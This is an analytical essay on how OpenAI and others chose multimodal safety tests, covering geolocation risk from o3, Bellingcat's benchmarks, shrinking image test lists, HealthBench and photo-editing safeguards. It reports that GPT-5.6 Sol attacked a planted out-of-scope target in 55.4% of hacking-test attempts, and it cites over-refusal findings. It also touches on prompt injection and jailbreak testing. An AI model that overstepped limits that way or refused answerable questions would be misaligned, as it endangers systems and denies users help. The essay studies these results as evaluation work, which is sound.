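Outside experts now seem to concentrate on the most severe risks. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. It says outside evaluators contributed to its judgements about systemic risks, and several of those it names worked on cybersecurity. One, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. For the ordinary policy areas, Anthropic credits its internal policy experts in the card, and it names no outside group when describing the child-safety tests. It may still consult Thorn and similar organisations. If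 it doesn't, the tests are somewhat less independent, but Anthropic can now repeat them for every release.

Anthropic could consult established organisations on child safety, elections and extremism. It is less obvious whom to consult about a model that describes nonexistent buttons on a remote control, as GPT-4V did for a blind tester. Asking about a remote control or the label on a pill bottle isn't misuse, so a list of risks based on a usage policy gives testers no reason to try it. The Claude 3 team found such errors because it graded answers for accuracy as well as harmlessness. The 2026 harmful-request score measures only whether a response helped with the requested harm, so it would not detect a misread dose on a label.

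## Geolocation and the release of o3 in 2025

In 2023, OpenAI tested how precisely GPT-4V could locate photos and was reassured that it rarely narrowed a location further than the city. In 2024, the company listed geolocation among the areas for GPT-4o's outside testers to examine but published no results. In April 2025, it released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer, with a system card that did not mention geolocation. By the next day, people were using the models to work out where photos were taken.

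### What the system card covered

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published on April 16, reports refusal evaluations with images for sexual content, self-harm, person identification and ungrounded inference. For the last two, OpenAI used both ordinary and adversarial requests. The scores below are the share of answers that met OpenAI's standard, with the earlier model o1 for comparison.

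| Image test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Person identification, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person identification, adversarial | 95% | 88% | 77% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 92% | 81% | 82% |

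The models scored about the same on ordinary requests, but adversarial attempts to get them to identify someone succeeded 23% of the time with o1 and 5% with o3. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts any of these tests used. It says the image tests also covered over-refusal, but the only over-refusal scores it published for questions put to the models come from text prompts.

When OpenAI introduced its tests for identification and ungrounded inference, it wrote that image inputs add "known safety risks". It had tested for both since GPT-4V, so the word "known" may be the best available clue to why it chose them.

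Outside testers also compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o, o1 and near-final versions of o3 and o4-mini side by side, looking for what OpenAI calls vision vulnerabilities. OpenAI asked them to create conversations that included images and led at least one model to give an answer they considered unsafe, and then to pick the least safe answer. It converted their choices into scores using Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Testers generally judged o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all three safer than GPT-4o.

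A tester could have tried geolocation here, because the instructions OpenAI describes don't restrict the subject. But OpenAI didn't break the scores down by subject, and ranking the models wouldn't reveal a fault they all shared, since one of the four would still rank as the safest even if they all named the right street.

The card's section on catastrophic risks describes another test with images, in which OpenAI gave the models 350 questions about fixing virology experiments in what it calls a multimodal setting. Every model, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI had left weapons out of its image testing in 2023 on the grounds that image input changed little, so this test extended that work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to track biological risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and geolocation fell into none of these three categories.

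The test in the o3 system card that comes closest to covering location uses text requests for sensitive personal data, and o3 scored 100% on it. A model could name the building in a photo of an empty balcony and still pass every image test in the table, because the photo contains no person to identify or judge. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section on the model's written reasoning to the web version of the card but did not change the list of image tests.

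### What cropping and web search add

The 2023 measurement no longer applied because, according to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini can reason while using tools to crop or transform an image, run Python code to analyse it, and search the web.

Cropping helps because a model may receive a shrunken copy of a large photo. If the system reduces a photo from 4,608 pixels high to 768, a licence plate 120 pixels wide would become 20 pixels wide, barely wider than one of the 16-pixel squares that an encoder turns into a token. If the model crops the original and enlarges the plate, it can fill dozens of squares. In a session that the programmer Simon Willison published, o3 suggested the Californian coast based on olive trees, California poppies and pastel-coloured houses. It then wrote code to crop a licence plate to try to confirm the state.

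Web search lets the model check such a guess. A photographed menu might show an unusual dish and its price but no address, and a search could match them to one restaurant. The model can then check whether the chairs in the photo match the restaurant's. A person could do this too, but it would take patience and some skill.

A geolocation test without web access would tend to understate the risk, because a stalker can use a location whether the model reasoned its way to it or found it by searching. In several of its capability tests, OpenAI reported only results without browsing, because a model that looks up the answers hasn't shown that it can reason its way to them. That makes sense when the test is meant to measure reasoning, as with a programming puzzle.

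The tools don't account for all of the models' ability. According to TechSpot, the technology site TechCrunch found that GPT-4o, which was released without this kind of image reasoning, gave the same answer as o3 more often than not, and faster. In one case o3 did clearly better, tracing a purple rhino head on a wall to a bar in Williamsburg, New York, while GPT-4o guessed a pub in the UK. Much of what alarmed people in April 2025 may therefore have been possible for months without attracting much notice.

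### The first week, and OpenAI's reply

BGR (2025) was already reporting a viral trend on the afternoon of April 17. Users uploaded selfies, menus and street scenes and told the model to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* gives an example in which the model identified a library at the University of Melbourne from a tightly cropped photo of books. The model placed another scene in Suriname after detecting that cars with steering wheels on the left were driving on the left side of the road.

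Most of these examples came from people who were impressed enough to post them, so the examples can't show how often the model succeeds. A small trial by photography journalists is slightly better evidence. For *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), PetaPixel's staff uploaded eight of their own pictures and counted five correct answers, apparently including one that was a mile off in Athens. ChatGPT identified the photographer's exact vantage point on a Japanese mountain, but it placed a cemetery in the wrong English city and, when pressed for the district in a photo of Istanbul, confidently gave the wrong one.

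Reporters soon raised the risk of doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address. OpenAI responded in a statement to TechCrunch, later reprinted by several outlets, that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful for accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". It also said that it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and that it monitored for abuse of its privacy policies.

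The first two protections closely match the system card's tests for sensitive personal data and person identification. Neither necessarily stops a model from naming the place in a photo, which is all a stalker needs if they already know whose photo it is. PC Gamer pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the models would refuse a request to name the place. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* made a similar objection, drawing on an article by Kelsey Piper of Vox. Piper had uploaded a family holiday photo showing only sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and o3 guessed the beach correctly.

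Monitoring could catch some of this misuse, such as one account uploading dozens of photos of the same person, but it would be much less useful against someone who asked once about one photo.

### Bellingcat's comparisons

In June 2025, Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that locates photos as part of its work, tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's own travel photos. The photos came from every continent, and some had no obvious clues such as signs or distinctive buildings. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a correct and specific place such as a neighbourhood or trail. It compared the models with Google Lens, which searches the web for similar images.

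GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's second test, found that o4-mini-high, a setting in which o4-mini reasons for longer, performed best. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that o3 and the standard o4-mini also beat Google Lens. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) noted that the margin was small and that every other model did worse than Lens.

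These results are probably the best public evidence on o3's marginal risk at release. They suggest that, on average, o3 added little to Lens, a free tool that anyone could already use. But Lens depends on finding similar pictures online, while a reasoning model can also use road markings or vegetation. The risk that o3 added was therefore concentrated in photos that Lens couldn't match. Those photos matter most to a stalker, and an average score doesn't show how many of them o3 solved.

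Bellingcat repeated the test in August 2025 with newer models, dropping five photos that it had since published. Google's AI Mode, a search tool built on Gemini, came first and was the only tool to recognise the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. On a photo of a street with skyscrapers, o4-mini-high had named the right street, but GPT-5 chose the wrong country even in its slower "Thinking" mode. Geolocation can evidently get worse from one release to the next, so a developer has to test each new model to know how well it geolocates photos.

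In October 2026 Bellingcat published a harder test. For *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. They used two scores. One follows GeoGuessr's rules and mainly rewards finding the right region, so a guess 500 metres away earns about as much as one 5 kilometres away. The other is logarithmic, so cutting the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50.

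The second score is more relevant to privacy, because a guess 5 kilometres off rarely lets anyone find a particular address. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within a kilometre, and the top ones placed more than half within 25 kilometres, but none reliably found the exact spot.

Postma and Ramalho recorded only five refusals, four from GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and one from a Mistral model. The stated reasons were that the image was unsuitable or lacked information, and none mentioned privacy. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok didn't refuse any of the photos. This is the clearest available evidence of how the large developers treat a simple location request in practice, whatever their written policies.

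### Other measurements since 2023

Academic tests suggest that how accurately models locate photos depends heavily on the kind of photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 25 models on four datasets. The models did poorly on generic street images but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media. A developer that tested only street scenes could conclude that its model was harmless and miss the photos that a stalker would be most likely to have. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data, and better with outdoor, urban and street-level scenes, so the privacy risk is also uneven.

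In 2026, Georgia Tech described GeoRC, a test its researchers built with reigning GeoGuessr world champion Radu Casapu and other strong players. The best AI model reached 90% accuracy, compared with 96% for the human team. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers, disputed OpenAI's 2023 view that GPT-4V could do little more than recognise a city or a famous monument. The results can't show whether OpenAI was wrong about GPT-4V, because the models tested included GPT-5 but not GPT-4V.

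Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of geolocation ability by a developer. Anthropic asked models to locate 6,000 Flickr photos without web search, other tools or the photos' hidden location data. The paper's results table also includes Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, and published results for GeoGuessr players.

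| Model or players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 km | – |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photos. The comparison with people is rough, because the human players saw Street View scenes instead of Flickr photos and could move around in them. Among the models, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed about 1.7 times as many photos within a kilometre. A developer that reported only the median would rate the two as equally risky, although Kimi K3 would be considerably more useful to a stalker.

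Anthropic treats geolocation as part of intelligence targeting, in which an agency identifies a person and then locates them. It argues that many people's protection is "not secrecy so much as cost", since the information is often available but analysts' time is expensive. Even if o3 finds nothing that an expert would miss, it lets people without the expertise or the money try. This is a good answer to the argument that o3 added little because a skilled person could already do the same work.

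Anthropic also introduced classifiers to block misuse of its models for surveillance and weapons development. They evidently allow ordinary questions, given how Claude models behaved in Bellingcat's test. Blocking requests that show signs of surveillance is more targeted than refusing every location request, but it depends on users revealing their purpose.

Privacy International's report *Nowhere to Hide?* (February 2026), from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, lists doxxing, covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and threats to women among the risks. It argues that these models can turn an ordinary photo into sensitive personal information. By that reasoning, OpenAI's promise to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information" should also cover some location requests.

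### Applying the four inputs to o3

OpenAI's white paper on red teaming, published five months before o3 was released, lists four factors that can guide which areas to test. Enough information is public to apply them to geolocation.

| Input | Evidence | Does it favour testing geolocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capability gains | The models could crop photos and search the web | Yes, strongly |
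| Known policy problems | OpenAI had raised the concern in 2023 but published no failures or refusal rate | Weakly |
| Context | People post many photos publicly, but other location tools already existed | Unclear |
| Expected uses | OpenAI named finding locations in emergencies as a use, though only after release | Probably |

The first input is the strongest because OpenAI didn't need to predict anything unusual. It had built the tools and described them in the system card's opening paragraph. The tools helped the model read small details, which was an obvious reason to repeat the 2023 measurement.

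The second input favours person identification instead. OpenAI had a rule against naming people in photos, which o1 still often broke in adversarial tests. OpenAI had published no comparable rule on geolocation that a grader could apply, which may be why only person identification stayed in the card.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have predicted that people would use o3 to find where photos were taken. The viral trend makes the demand look more predictable in hindsight than it may have been. Still, OpenAI knew that early GPT-4V users had often asked for descriptions of their photos, and "where is this?" is a natural question to ask about a picture.

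Besides stalking, a test could have looked for harms from confident wrong answers, which could, for example, send a rescue team to the wrong valley.

Together, these inputs would probably have led OpenAI to run at least a modest test of geolocation. OpenAI could have run o3, with and without its tools, on a few hundred unpublished photos and compared it with GPT-4o and Google Lens on how often each placed a photo within 1 kilometre and 25 kilometres of its true location. It could also have measured refusals and over-refusals with a second set of prompts, giving the user a harmless purpose in some conversations and a threatening one in others.

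Since the inputs aren't weighted, this doesn't prove that OpenAI departed from its own procedure. OpenAI may also have run such a test without publishing it.

### Omission or acceptance

The other reading, which has a fair amount of support, is that OpenAI considered geolocation and decided to allow it. In 2023 OpenAI treated the ability as both useful and worrying, and its 2025 statement presented it as a benefit. According to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, the company confirmed that the models could find locations. Journalists use geolocation to verify photos, and a blanket refusal would also stop people from asking where an old family picture was taken. The small margin over Google Lens is further support for this reading.

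But the statement came after the trend had started, and a company could give the same answer whether it had weighed the risk beforehand or was looking for a defence. OpenAI could also have accepted the risk and still included it in the system card, with two sentences explaining that it had measured the ability and considered the benefits greater, much as it had discussed the subject in 2023.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart:

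- A threat model or risk rating from before April 16 that mentions geolocation and records a decision would show acceptance. If OpenAI's planning documents never mention it, omission is more likely.
- Pre-release measurements of how close o3 could get would show that the company knew what it was accepting.
- The instructions to outside testers, and their conversations in the side-by-side comparison, would reveal whether anyone tried location requests and how OpenAI classified the answers.
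- A written rule for the model, such as answering questions about landmarks but declining to find a private home when the user wants to confront someone, would suggest a deliberate policy, especially if OpenAI had tested it.

A geolocation test in a later system card would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI might add one either to correct an oversight or to check a risk it had knowingly accepted.

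It seems unlikely that OpenAI simply forgot about geolocation, which had been on its list for GPT-4o less than a year earlier. The public record best fits a mixture of the two readings, in which OpenAI had accepted geolocation when its models were worse at it and applied that judgment to o3 without publishing a new measurement. This is an inference, and a document dated before the release could overturn it.

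## From open exploration to a fixed list: OpenAI's image tests in 2025 and 2026

On July 17, 2025, three months after releasing o3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model related to o3 that operates websites through a visual browser, runs code and can connect to a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a different set of six image tests. They consist of requests that combine text with an image and that OpenAI's policies forbid the model to fulfil. The score is the share of answers that were not unsafe.

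| Image test | ChatGPT agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Extremism | 99.1% | 95.8% |
| Illicit conduct | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Attack planning | 99.5% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Erotic content | 99.4% | 98.2% |

OpenAI didn't explain why it chose these six or say how many prompts it used. Most of the names also appear in its text tests for disallowed content, so it probably started from its content policies, as Google does.

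The new list kept only self-harm and sexual content from the image tests in o3's card. It left out person identification and ungrounded inference, the two areas where o3 had scored lowest.

In 2023, OpenAI chose the risk areas it published partly after seeing what outside experts had found. Its 2025 image tests have no visible link to red teaming. For ChatGPT agent, however, OpenAI had human red teamers work on biological risk and prompt injection, and the prompt injection work led to a repeatable test. Using scenarios the red teamers had found, OpenAI measured how often the agent ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser. The agent ignored them 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the o3 version of Operator, an earlier browsing agent. In a similar test with a text browser, the figure was 99.5%, but OpenAI had generated those examples artificially, so the gap between the two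 browsers may have little to do with images.

### The same tests on later models

OpenAI's general approach changed little over the following months. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Seven months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed image scores for several models in the series side by side.

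| Image test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Erotic content | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |

Illicit conduct and attack planning are missing from the list of image tests. OpenAI described the remaining tests as the ones it had introduced with ChatGPT agent and didn't mention the two omissions. It still reported scores for violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour in its main safety benchmark, but didn't say whether any of those conversations included an image.

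OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was generally on par with its predecessors and that its small regressions were not statistically significant. This is plausible for the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 but less convincing across the whole series, because the failure rate for erotic content rose at every step, from 0.1% to 1.4%. A score of 99.9% implies at least 667 graded answers, since a single failure among fewer would round to 99.8% or lower. With that many independent answers, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real decline, because it comes from the most striking of four rows and the answers may not be independent. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could easily miss a slow decline.

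GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the image tests, apart from a drop on hate that was not statistically significant. Sol had already scored 99.9% on hate, which left almost no room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October 7, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October 26, still gave the image tests their own section, headed "Vision".

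### Where the 2023 subjects went

A system card may still cover a subject that OpenAI no longer tests with images. The table pairs the subjects OpenAI examined with images in 2023 with the closest tests in its system cards from ChatGPT agent onward.

| Subject in 2023 | Closest later test | Images in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | Image test for hate | Yes |
| Illicit advice | Image test for illicit conduct | In 2025; no published image score for GPT-5.6 |
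| Text in screenshots | Prompt injection in a visual browser | Yes |
| Stereotyping | Fairness tests using written questions and users' names | No |
| Disinformation | A jailbreak test that also covers abuse and hate | None mentioned |
| Person identification | Refusal of tasks that invade privacy | None mentioned |
| Ungrounded inference | Refusal of high-stakes decisions based on sensitive data | None mentioned |
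| Medical advice | HealthBench | None mentioned |
| Geolocation and CAPTCHA solving | No heading of their own | – |

OpenAI's tests still partly cover person identification. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent should not go online to find or infer personal data "over which people have high expectations of privacy", and the agent correctly refused privacy-invasive tasks 98.5% of the time. This rule should cover a user who uploads a photo of a stranger and asks for their home address, but the published result doesn't show whether the agent refuses as reliably when the request starts with a photo. The agent also scored 93.2% on the personal data row of its main safety benchmark, but the GPT-5.6 version of the benchmark has no such row.

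The tests that replaced those for ungrounded inference are more limited. ChatGPT agent is supposed to refuse to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. It passed all ten of OpenAI's manual tests, but ten passes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%. The tests also concern what the agent does with data it already has, whereas OpenAI's worry in 2023 was that a model would look at a face and make something up.

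OpenAI stopped publishing photo-based results for several of these subjects, but it may still test them privately. It has also moved some image risks to separate documents. Its *Deployment safety* page lists recent cards for its image generator and for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

### Medical advice becomes a normal use

OpenAI changed its position most clearly on medicine. In 2023 it called GPT-4V unfit for any medical function, largely because the model read medical images inconsistently. By 2026, OpenAI began the health section of its cards by stating that chatbots can help people understand their health and "help health professionals deliver better care". It was now measuring how good the model's medical answers were, and no longer asking whether the model should give them.

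Its main measure is HealthBench, which covers performance and safety. The model writes open-ended replies in conversations about health, and a grader scores each reply against a list of criteria for that conversation. OpenAI reports four versions: the original, a harder one, Consensus, and HealthBench Professional, which covers uses by clinicians.

A longer reply has more chances to satisfy the rubric, even if a patient would find it harder to use, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,863 characters, so its raw score of 48.0 fell by about 8.4 points to 39.6.

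| Length-adjusted score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 | 25.4 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 39.6 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Scores on the original HealthBench barely improved between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, while scores on HealthBench Professional rose by 18.5 points. OpenAI thinks the original is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between models mean little, which can happen even when scores are far below 100. It prefers HealthBench Professional because improvements on that test have better predicted improvements on its other internal tests.

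OpenAI describes HealthBench as a benchmark of chat responses and doesn't mention images for any version, so the tests probably use only written conversations. An average score also doesn't show how many replies would have harmed someone. A model that gives consistently mediocre advice could score 60, the same as one that gives mostly excellent advice with an occasional dangerous error.

OpenAI had good reasons to change its position. People ask medical questions despite the warnings in system cards, so measuring and improving the answers probably protects more of them than a warning does. But OpenAI based its original warning mainly on mistakes with images, and the health scores it now publishes appear to come from text-based tests. Those scores are much stronger evidence that the model can be relied on to answer a written question about symptoms than to interpret a photo of a rash.

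OpenAI has also added tests of conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user has a long conversation with the model, reacting to what it writes, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI says this can reveal problems that appear only in long conversations. OpenAI doesn't mention simulated users sending photos.

### Tests built from past failures

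OpenAI's older text tests had become too easy to show small changes in safety by the time it released ChatGPT agent, which scored between 98.8% and 100% in every category. OpenAI called the test set "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it. It introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, which uses long conversations that resemble real use of its products. ChatGPT agent scored 80.3% on threatening harassment in this set.

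By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was describing these benchmarks as deliberately difficult, built around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The scores are therefore much lower than a typical user's experience would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the benchmark conversations about sexual content. OpenAI also estimated how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use by having it rewrite the final answer in past ChatGPT conversations. In that simulation, the rate for disallowed sexual content was 0.07%, more than 70 times lower, though the two categories may not match exactly.

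Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over older ones. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built entirely from the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 98%, although they are equally safe. The Production Benchmarks are less lopsided, but the same effect could account for part of any improvement over the models whose mistakes supplied the cases. OpenAI acknowledged a similar effect in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. Automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse.

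Hard cases are still useful for finding regressions. GPT-5.5 scored 80.0% on gore, OpenAI's name for gratuitously graphic content, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% and Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 58.5%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, but every gore score in its table fits a set of 65. If that is right, Sol failed six more conversations than GPT-5.5, which could easily be chance, and Luna failed 14 more, which is probably too many to be chance.

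OpenAI has not announced anything comparable for images. It left conversations with images out of the simulation of ordinary use without giving a reason, and it doesn't say whether the Production Benchmarks include any. The image tests have no category for gore, even though a photo of an injury is an obvious way for the subject to come up.

### Cybersecurity, biology and agents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards when a model is rated High or Critical for a severe risk, and these ratings have risen quickly. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, in March 2026, became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability.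 GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's testing effort matched these ratings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single A100 AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The GPT-6 Astra card has about a page on image tests and nearly 30 pages on whether people can monitor the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

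OpenAI also moved its assessment of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks near the front of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists it as section 2, whereas it was section 10 for GPT-6 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and the larger one is also rated High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following day, describes how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment before wide internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

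OpenAI explains some of its new agent tests far better than the six image tests. One agent test followed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which arose from difficult problems in a hacking benchmark. OpenAI took the hardest problems from that benchmark and planted an extra target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test system. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Readers can see what prompted the test, what counts as a failure, and why one clean result doesn't prove that Astra would respect every boundary.

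It makes sense for OpenAI to put most of its effort here, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do far more damage than one that guesses a stranger's job from a photo. That is a reason to direct additional effort here, but it doesn't explain why the image list shrank from six categories to four for GPT-5.6, since rerunning two automated tests would have taken very little effort.

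### For and against a fixed list

A fixed list of tests takes little work to run, and OpenAI, like Google, now releases models too often to organise a long outside red-teaming campaign for each one. Between July 9 and November 17, 2026, it published safety results for new or updated general-purpose models at least eight times. Repeating the same tests also gives readers image scores they lacked for GPT-4o, so they can see how results for extremism and erotic content change from one model to the next.

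However, the comparison works only within a single table. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards may not be comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It therefore reports updated scores for older models beside those for the new one. If a future card left out the older models, readers would lose most of the benefit of a fixed list.

The image tests were also nearly saturated when OpenAI introduced them. ChatGPT agent scored at least 97.9% in every category. In the same system card, OpenAI called its standard text tests uninformative at similar scores. The company has since retired two prompt-injection tests because they were saturated. It replaced the easy text tests with harder ones but was still using the 2025 image tests for GPT-6 Astra.

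A high score is still useful because it shows that the model hasn't lost its basic safeguards. But these tests can't detect over-refusal, because they include only requests the model shouldn't fulfil. ChatGPT agent over-refused in a written test of bias, where most of its mistakes on questions with a clear answer came from declining to answer. A model that did the same with photos might refuse to tell a blind user what someone is wearing.

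A fixed list is most likely to miss new uses. OpenAI can add categories, and it introduced its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, these tests covered six areas, including eating disorders. A teenager worried about their weight might well upload a selfie and ask what the model thinks, but OpenAI doesn't mention photos in describing these tests, and its image list has no category that clearly covers this use.

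According to the August update, OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most people use the models that way. This is sensible for estimating everyday safety, but it would probably understate what a determined stalker could learn from a photo with a model that, like o3, can reason about it at length.

OpenAI could fix much of this with methods it already uses for text. It could build a harder test set from image conversations that its models handled badly, drawn from users who allow it to use their data. The set would probably include misread labels and mistaken refusals as well as hateful pictures. Privacy may make photos harder to use than text, particularly when they show people who never consented, but OpenAI hasn't said whether that is why it hasn't done this.

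## Editing photos of real people: OpenAI's image tools and Grok

In the image tests OpenAI has repeated since ChatGPT agent, the model looks at a picture and writes an answer. Many AI tools can now also edit the picture. The person most at risk is then often the one shown, who isn't using the tool and may not know that anyone uploaded the picture.

Image editing can also combine harmless text and a harmless image into something harmful. A request to put a cartoon character in a bikini is innocent, but the same request with a real woman's holiday photo produces a sexualised picture of her that she never agreed to. OpenAI's models have refused to name people in photos since GPT-4V, but that doesn't protect against this harm, because a tool can undress someone without identifying them. Filters and graders can't detect consent either, since the user may be editing a picture of herself.

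### Tests that follow from new abilities

OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o in March 2025 and explained its choice of tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The company focused on "marginal risks", which here meant dangers that its earlier DALL·E image generators had not posed. It began with three new abilities:

- taking in one or more pictures and returning a changed version
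- producing pictures that look like photographs
- following detailed instructions, including for text and diagrams

OpenAI then considered what harm these abilities could do, alone or together. For example, someone could alter a photo in a way that harms the person in it, or ask for a diagram for making a weapon. Staff tested the raw model first and used the results to help choose focus areas for outside red teamers, who came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

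The effect of this reasoning is clearest in the rules on children. At launch, users could ask for a realistic picture of an imaginary child, within OpenAI's other rules, but could not edit an uploaded photo of a real one. To enforce this, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and everything else. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic children and missed about 33, so other safeguards would have to stop harmful edits of those photos. Only 80% of the images it labelled as children showed one, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

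OpenAI chose some of the other categories for different reasons. It repeated bias tests that allowed a comparison with DALL·E 3, and it blocked imitations of living artists' styles because artists were concerned about them. It also loosened its rule on public figures. DALL·E had tried to block all pictures of them, but the new tool allowed pictures of adults unless they opted out, partly to permit satire and political speech.

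OpenAI turned thousands of the red teamers' conversations into an automatic test. Its system card shows the trade-off from adding a safeguard more clearly than most do. With filters on prompts and finished images, 4.5% of results broke policy, and the system refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, violations fell to 2.9%, but refusals of acceptable requests rose to 14.4%.

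The addendum is less informative about photo editing, the first danger it lists. OpenAI generated test conversations with and without uploaded images but combined the results. Another test, based on realistic use, contained only text prompts. OpenAI described "heightened safeguards" against sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) but included deepfakes in a general score for erotic content. The evidence on weapons diagrams is even more limited. Red teamers supplied 25 examples of requests for illicit instructions, and a perfect score on 25 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%.

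When developers choose which risks to test by marginal risk, the result also depends heavily on what they compare the new model with. OpenAI compared its model with its own older products, so photo editing counted as new even though people had doctored photos with other software for decades. This is a cautious choice, because a developer that compared its model with everything already online could point to existing "nudify" apps, conclude that its model added no risk, and skip the category.

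### What changed in the 2026 cards

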